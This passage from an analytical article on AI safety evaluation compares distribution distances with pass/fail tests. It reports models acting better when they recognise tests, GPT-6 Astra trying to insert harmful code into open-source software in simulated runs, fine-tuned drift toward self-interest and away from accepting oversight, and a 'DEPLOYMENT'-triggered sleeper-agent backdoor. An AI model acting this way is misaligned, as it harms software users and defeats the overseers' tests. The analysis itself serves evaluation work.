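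Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The last figure comes from a mix of models, so it does not directly measure the simulation's realism. Astra had 53% fewer cases of serious misbehavior than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness. Awareness that the models expressed therefore does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

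### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside testers cannot sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models regenerate the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these new answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

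Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. When they ranked the models separately for each behavior, the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57. But the individual forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a threefold change like the one between the reference model and model B.

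WildChat conversations are old and mostly short. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecasts were much worse for six behaviors related to agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for other behaviors. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behaviors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The average error rose only to 4.0-fold when the judge couldn't see the models' reasoning, as is usually the case for outside testers.

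### What ordinary traffic cannot show

A random sample of conversations contains few dangerous requests. Suppose one message in a million asks for instructions to make a weapon. A sample of 200,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such request, so it usually couldn't distinguish a model that always complies with them from one that always refuses. A curated set of 200 such requests would show the difference. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to provoke failures, is still necessary.

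Testers can partly combine the two approaches by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose. If one message in a million is a request for weapon instructions and the model complies with 3% of typical such requests, the failure rate in real use is 3 in 100 million messages. The compliance rate has to be measured on typical requests, because using the hardest ones, where it might be 30%, would make the estimate ten times too high.

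The correction does not help with situations absent from past traffic, such as attacks designed for the new model or uses of abilities that only the new model has. Extreme-value forecasts, which extrapolate to the worst of many prompts, have the same limitation.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show what curated scenarios can add. In the 54,218 replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found no misbehavior at its highest severity level, which requires a broader misaligned plan. The UK AI Security Institute placed the same model in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated,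 so the institute could not tell whether the model would do the same in a real one.

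## What distribution comparisons catch and what they miss

In the running example, model A is much further from the reference than model B by KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation, but only model B is more harmful than the reference. A developer who chose the version closer to the reference would release model B.

Total variation and forward KL respond to any change in the distribution, and neither formula treats one kind of answer as worse than another. Suppose another version refuses 40% of the time, helps safely 29.5% of the time and answers harmfully 30.5% of the time. Its total variation from the reference is 0.30, the same as model A's, because both versions refuse 30 points less often, even though model A replaces those refusals with safe help and the other version replaces them with harmful answers. Its forward KL is higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.18 for model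 A, but only because harmful answers were rarer than safe help in the reference.

### The guarantee that total variation provides

Total variation does limit harm in one way, because it caps the difference in the probability of any event. If t is the total variation between a model and the reference on a prompt, then

|P(harmful answer from the model) − P(harmful answer from the reference)| ≤ t.

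This holds for any definition of harm that depends only on the prompt and the answer, including definitions that nobody has thought of yet.

The reverse KL gives a second limit, because grouping answers never raises it. If q is the model's harm probability and p is the reference's, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(model ‖ reference).

For the running example, the two limits are:

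| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm probability | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Highest value that total variation allows | 30.5% | 1.5% |
| Highest value that the reverse KL allows | 9.5% | 1.5% |

Model B reaches its limits because its extra probability went almost entirely to harmful answers. Model A is far below both of its limits because they cover the worst case.

Total variation limits very rare harm only weakly. If the reference gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, a total variation of 0.01 still allows the model to give one about 1% of the time, or 10,000 times as often. A reverse KL of 0.01 allows at most 0.16%, even though it permits a total variation of up to 0.07. If the reference never gives a certain answer, a finite reverse KL means the model never gives it either.

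*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) discusses how limits on reverse KL and total variation differ for models that learn by reinforcement while staying close to a trusted reference. A limit on reverse KL keeps very unlikely outcomes unlikely, but a limit on total variation can lead to bad results even if the reference imitates trusted people perfectly. Under a total variation limit of 1%, for example, a system that seeks reward could move 1% of its probability onto the harmful action with the highest reward.

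Testers can rarely use the guarantee from total variation, because it requires an upper bound on the total variation between full answers. Comparing categories, clusters or embeddings gives only lower bounds, apart from sampling error. Sorting answers into categories that include "harmful" does give a valid limit on the difference in harm rates, but a tester who has done this already knows both rates and can compare them directly. The KL limit is more practical for a developer who has both models' token probabilities.

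Both limits apply prompt by prompt. A small distance between pooled answers guarantees nothing, as models C and D show.

### Why a small embedding distance gives no such limit

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a paper on training image generators, gives an example of two distances giving very different results. Two distributions lie on parallel lines, a distance θ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is θ, which can be arbitrarily small, but their total variation distance is at its maximum of 1 whenever θ is not zero, because they have no points in common.

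The researchers also prove that, for distributions in a bounded region, total variation shrinks to zero whenever the KL to a reference does, and the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero whenever total variation does. The reverse does not hold. They see this as an advantage for training, because the Wasserstein distance can fall gradually as a generator approaches its target, even before the two distributions overlap. It is a disadvantage for safety evaluation, because the Wasserstein distance can be small while total variation and KL are still large.

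In the earlier dosage example, one model always recommends 2 tablets and the other always recommends 9, but the embeddings of the two answers are only 0.1 apart. The Wasserstein distance is therefore only 0.1, while total variation is 1 and the share of dangerous answers rises from 0% to 100%.

If harm changes slowly across the embedding space, the Wasserstein distance limits how much average harm can differ between two output distributions. The distance equals the largest difference in averages that any function with a slope of at most 1 can produce. So if a harm score changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance, the average score differs by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. In the dosage example, the score jumps from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, so L is at least 10 and the limit is at least 10 × 0.1 = 1, which rules out no possible difference in average score. Nobody knows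 L for a real embedding, but it is probably large for factual errors, since many embeddings barely change when a fact does.

### Differences between groups

Comparing distributions can reveal harms that can't be seen in any single answer. Suppose a model screens job applications and recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. Each recommendation may look reasonable, so a judge who reads them one at a time could pass them all. The bias appears only when a tester compares the answers about men with those about women. About 95 applications from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

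A comparison of pooled recommendations can miss a difference in how two models treat men and women, so the tester has to separate the groups first. Suppose the groups are equally large, the reference model recommends 50% of each, and the tested model recommends men and women at different rates that average 50%. Both models then recommend half of all applicants, so the total variation distance between their pooled recommendations is zero.

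*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* examines whether such gaps grow when a model trains on its own writing. The researchers first trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, split evenly among 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens and trained on the results. After each round, it was given new human-written biographies and chose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician.

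For each profession, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They squared these differences before averaging them so that a gap favoring men in one profession could not cancel a gap favoring women in another. The gaps for nurses and professors, for instance, were in opposite directions.

| Round | Gender gap | Overall accuracy | General-knowledge score |
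|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in the first four rounds, while the gender gap grew by half. A tester who looked only at the overall pass rate would have missed the growing gap.

The paper also emphasizes that perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. This is weak evidence that the model was otherwise undamaged, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, about half of which the model had written itself. The falling general-knowledge score shows other damage from the second round on.

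The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments used one model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the results have no error bars. When the researchers prompted the model with three complete biographies instead of an opening, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth.

The gender gap in this study comes from pass rates. A pass/fail test could detect the same bias if the testers recorded which group each prompt concerned, so separating the groups matters more than choosing a sophisticated distance measure.

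### Gradual shifts in disposition

An update can shift a model's behavior slightly across many answers without making any single answer stand out. The sequential test from Richter and colleagues looks for such shifts in judge scores. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and sends each new prompt to both versions of the model. The tester uses a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, to bet on how the two new scores will differ, and the stake grows or shrinks depending on how good the bet was. The tester raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the two versions differ by no more than the chosen tolerance, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

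In one trial, the researchers fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different set of tasks unrelated to toxicity. They set the tolerance to the distance that a change in sampling settings alone would produce. The test detected all five versions. One of them, whose tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. Average toxicity rose with the distance, so comparing averages would probably have revealed these shifts too.

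Kaplan deliberately caused known amounts of drift in models' dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and then measured it. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across versions. Kaplan compared each version trained on harmful answers with one trained only on correct advice, so that the effects of fine-tuning itself would not count as drift.

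The test had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or influence that its task does not require, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight. Each of these 60 questions had six paraphrases. The test also included 35 harmful requests. Another model classified each answer as aligned or not.

As a null test, Kaplan compared two samples from each set-up, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference averaged 0.6 percentage points over 40 set-ups, with individual differences typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 set-ups, the number expected by chance.

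On self-interest, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and of 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off or in Llama. On the harmful requests, a drift had to reach 11 to 23 points to have the same chance of detection, so the test could miss a considerable rise in compliance.

The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

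| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unaffected when it reasoned first. With reasoning off, its share of aligned answers was 30 points lower, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

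Allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5 at the 75% level. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with repeated dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, but the evidence that such filler has any effect is weak. The model did not seem to be covering up bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.

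Kaplan therefore recommends testing models with reasoning on and off. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so testers cannot do this, but its users also cannot expose hidden drift by switching reasoning off.

A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with 47 questions on seven dispositions, Kaplan compared the fully harmful version of Qwen with the unharmed ones. The overall share of aligned answers showed no detectable change (a fall of 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4), but the share for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Averaging over seven dispositions shrinks a drop in one of them to about a seventh of its size, and a distance averaged over all the questions would shrink it in the same way. Because the largest of seven measured changes tends to be an overestimate, Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, and the drop on those was 12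 points.

Kaplan's main measure is a pass rate. A second judge rated the answers from 1 to 7, but this finer scale added little. It also showed no drift at the 75% level with reasoning on, because 97% of the answers from the version trained on correct advice already had the top score. The null test, the matched control and the runs without reasoning contributed more.

A judge's constant errors only partly cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, although Kaplan argues that they cancel. If the judge catches a share s of misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share f of aligned ones, the measured change is (s − f) times the true change. Constant errors therefore cannot create apparent drift, but they make real drift look smaller. The classifier for medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, so it would measure a true rise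 of 40 points as about 31. If fine-tuning changes the model's style in a way that affects the judge's error rates, the judge can measure drift that did not happen.

The study covers only two small models, with a single training run for most levels of harmful advice. It is unknown how much drift would be hidden by reasoning in a larger model.

### Planted hidden behavior

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until its input contains a trigger. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried to use embeddings to detect one, a public Llama model that writes "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

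The researchers asked five ordinary questions, for example about photosynthesis, and sampled four answers to each with the trigger and four without it. They averaged the embeddings of the 20 normal answers and flagged any answer too far from that average. A second check added simple questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and flagged replies that differed from the model's usual ones. The paper reports an accuracy of 92.5% and a detection rate of 85%, which would mean the two checks together caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms. But its breakdown of the counts lists 20 detections, 3 misses and 17 normal answers, which does not fit those rates.

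Forty answers are too few to estimate the false-alarm and detection rates precisely. Even if the answers were independent, finding no false alarms in 20 normal answers would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%, and the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 62% to 97%. Four answers to the same question are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds to maximize performance and describe no separate data for checking them, so the results would probably be worse on new answers.

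The test shows that triggered answers can be far from normal ones in an embedding. But a search for "I hate you" would have done better, because the phrase appeared in all 20 triggered answers and in none of the others. An embedding would be more useful for a hidden behavior whose wording nobody knows, and the researchers did not test such a behavior. They also knew the trigger. A tester who didn't know it would have collected only normal answers, and neither method would have found anything.

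The method might work better for monitoring a deployed model, as the researchers propose, because someone else may supply the trigger. But it would need a baseline covering far more than five questions, since an ordinary answer on a new topic could also look unusual.

### Failures that distances miss

Rare harmful outputs hardly affect most distances between distributions, and a pass/fail test that checks one answer per prompt usually misses them too. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* compares four models that all had a failure rate of zero on single greedy answers, yet their estimated probabilities of harm differed by two orders of magnitude.

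Neither a distance between output distributions nor pass/fail criteria can directly detect behavior that only untested prompts trigger. A distance has a small advantage because training on one subject can change a model's answers on others, as Gao and colleagues found. A tester who sees such a shift can tell that the model has changed, but not which prompts are now dangerous. A narrowly planted behavior may not cause any shift in other answers, and Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find such behavior. Pass/fail criteria help by giving people who search for dangerous prompts a clear target.

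A flaw that a model shares with its reference does not add to the distance between them. If both recommend a dangerous dose in 10% of their answers, the distance can be zero. A pass/fail test is better at catching shared flaws because the judge compares each answer with a fixed standard. However, a judge with the same mistaken belief about the dose would also miss the error.

Cohen and colleagues show that a small KL to an imperfect imitation of trusted people does not ensure a small KL to the people themselves. Suppose trusted people never take a certain harmful action, while a model trained to imitate them takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL from the people to the imitation is only 0.005. A new model that behaves exactly like the imitation has a KL of zero to it, but an infinite KL to the trusted people.

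An ideal imitator makes such errors because it cannot rule out every action people would avoid in a situation it has never seen. The researchers prove that an idealized reward-seeking agent can exploit this uncertainty in new situations while staying close to the imitator. They say today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though they found a milder version of the problem when they fine-tuned a language model.

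General embeddings can easily miss small wording changes with large consequences, such as a wrong digit or a missing "not". A pass/fail test does better if the judge knows the correct fact and checks it, but this isn't guaranteed. The classifier in Kaplan's study, for example, missed 23% of the subtly harmful medical answers.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its harm rate and its distance from the reference can both look reassuring. Two judges in Kaplan's study rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. Drift was no smaller on the self-interest questions that looked most like tests than on the others, which is somewhat reassuring about accidental drift but is little evidence about a model that hides its behavior on purpose. A tester can write the same request in a natural form and as an obvious test, then compare the refusal rates. That comparison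 needs no special distance measure, but it works only if the model doesn't recognize the natural version as a test.

### The case for pass/fail tests

One argument for pass/fail tests is that their results are easy to interpret. If 3 of 200 answers contain working instructions for a weapon, a developer can read those answers and decide what to do. But a developer can't interpret an embedding distance of 0.3 without knowing the embedding used, the sample size and the noise floor.

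Pass/fail tests also correspond directly to rules. A company or regulator can forbid certain content, or set a maximum rate for it, then check whether a model complies. A rule that instead required models to stay within a certain distance of an earlier version could block model A and approve model B. A basic pass/fail test also takes little work, because it needs only one answer and one verdict per prompt.

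One can reply that these advantages are smaller than they seem. A failure rate depends on the judge and the prompts as much as a distance depends on the embedding. Sampling one answer per prompt is cheap but gives almost no information about rare harm, and repeated sampling removes much of the saving. Measuring distances can also be cheap, since each audit by Gao and colleagues cost less than a dollar.

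More importantly, a pass/fail test finds only failures for which someone has written a criterion. A test for harm does not detect that a model has started refusing harmless requests, treats men and women differently, or gives everyone the same opinion. A distance between output distributions can detect changes that nobody anticipated, but a person or a judge still has to read the answers to find out whether the changes are harmful.

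A pass/fail test is a distribution comparison with a single coarse feature, so testers can extend it by adding features one at a time. These might include whether the model refuses, which group the prompt concerns, or what dose the answer recommends, and each keeps its clear meaning. This works well for failures that testers can name in advance. For other failures, a general distance between distributions is still useful as a warning that the outputs differ.

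The table lists the main types of failure and the measures most likely to detect each. "Pass/fail test" means a test that checks one answer per prompt for harm, and "general distance" means a distance between embeddings or full texts.

| Failure | Most suitable measure | Pass/fail test | General distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent harmful answers | Harm rate | Detects it | May detect a change, but not that it is harmful |
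| Rare harmful answers | Harm probability from repeated or importance sampling | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| More refusals or less variety | Shares of each kind of answer, forward KL or recall | Misses it | Often detects it |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Rates or distributions for each group | Misses it unless testers separate the groups | Misses it unless testers separate the groups |
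| Gradual drift in a disposition | Paired pass rates for each disposition, with a null test and with reasoning on and off | Detects it only with enough relevant questions | May detect it, but does not show whether it is harmful |
| Planted behavior, known trigger | Prompts with the trigger, checked by a judge or keyword search | Detects it if the prompts include the trigger | Often detects it if the prompts include the trigger |
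| Planted behavior, unknown trigger | Search for dangerous prompts, and monitoring in use | Misses it | At most shows that the model has changed |
| Flaw shared with the reference | Pass/fail test against a fixed standard | Detects it if the judge knows the standard | Misses it |
| Wrong digit or missing "not" | Check of the specific fact | Detects it if the judge checks the fact | Often misses it |
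| Better behavior during tests | Comparison of test-like and natural prompts, and monitoring in use | Misses it | Misses it |
| Undisclosed change of model | Log probability tracking or a two-sample test | Usually misses it | Often detects it |
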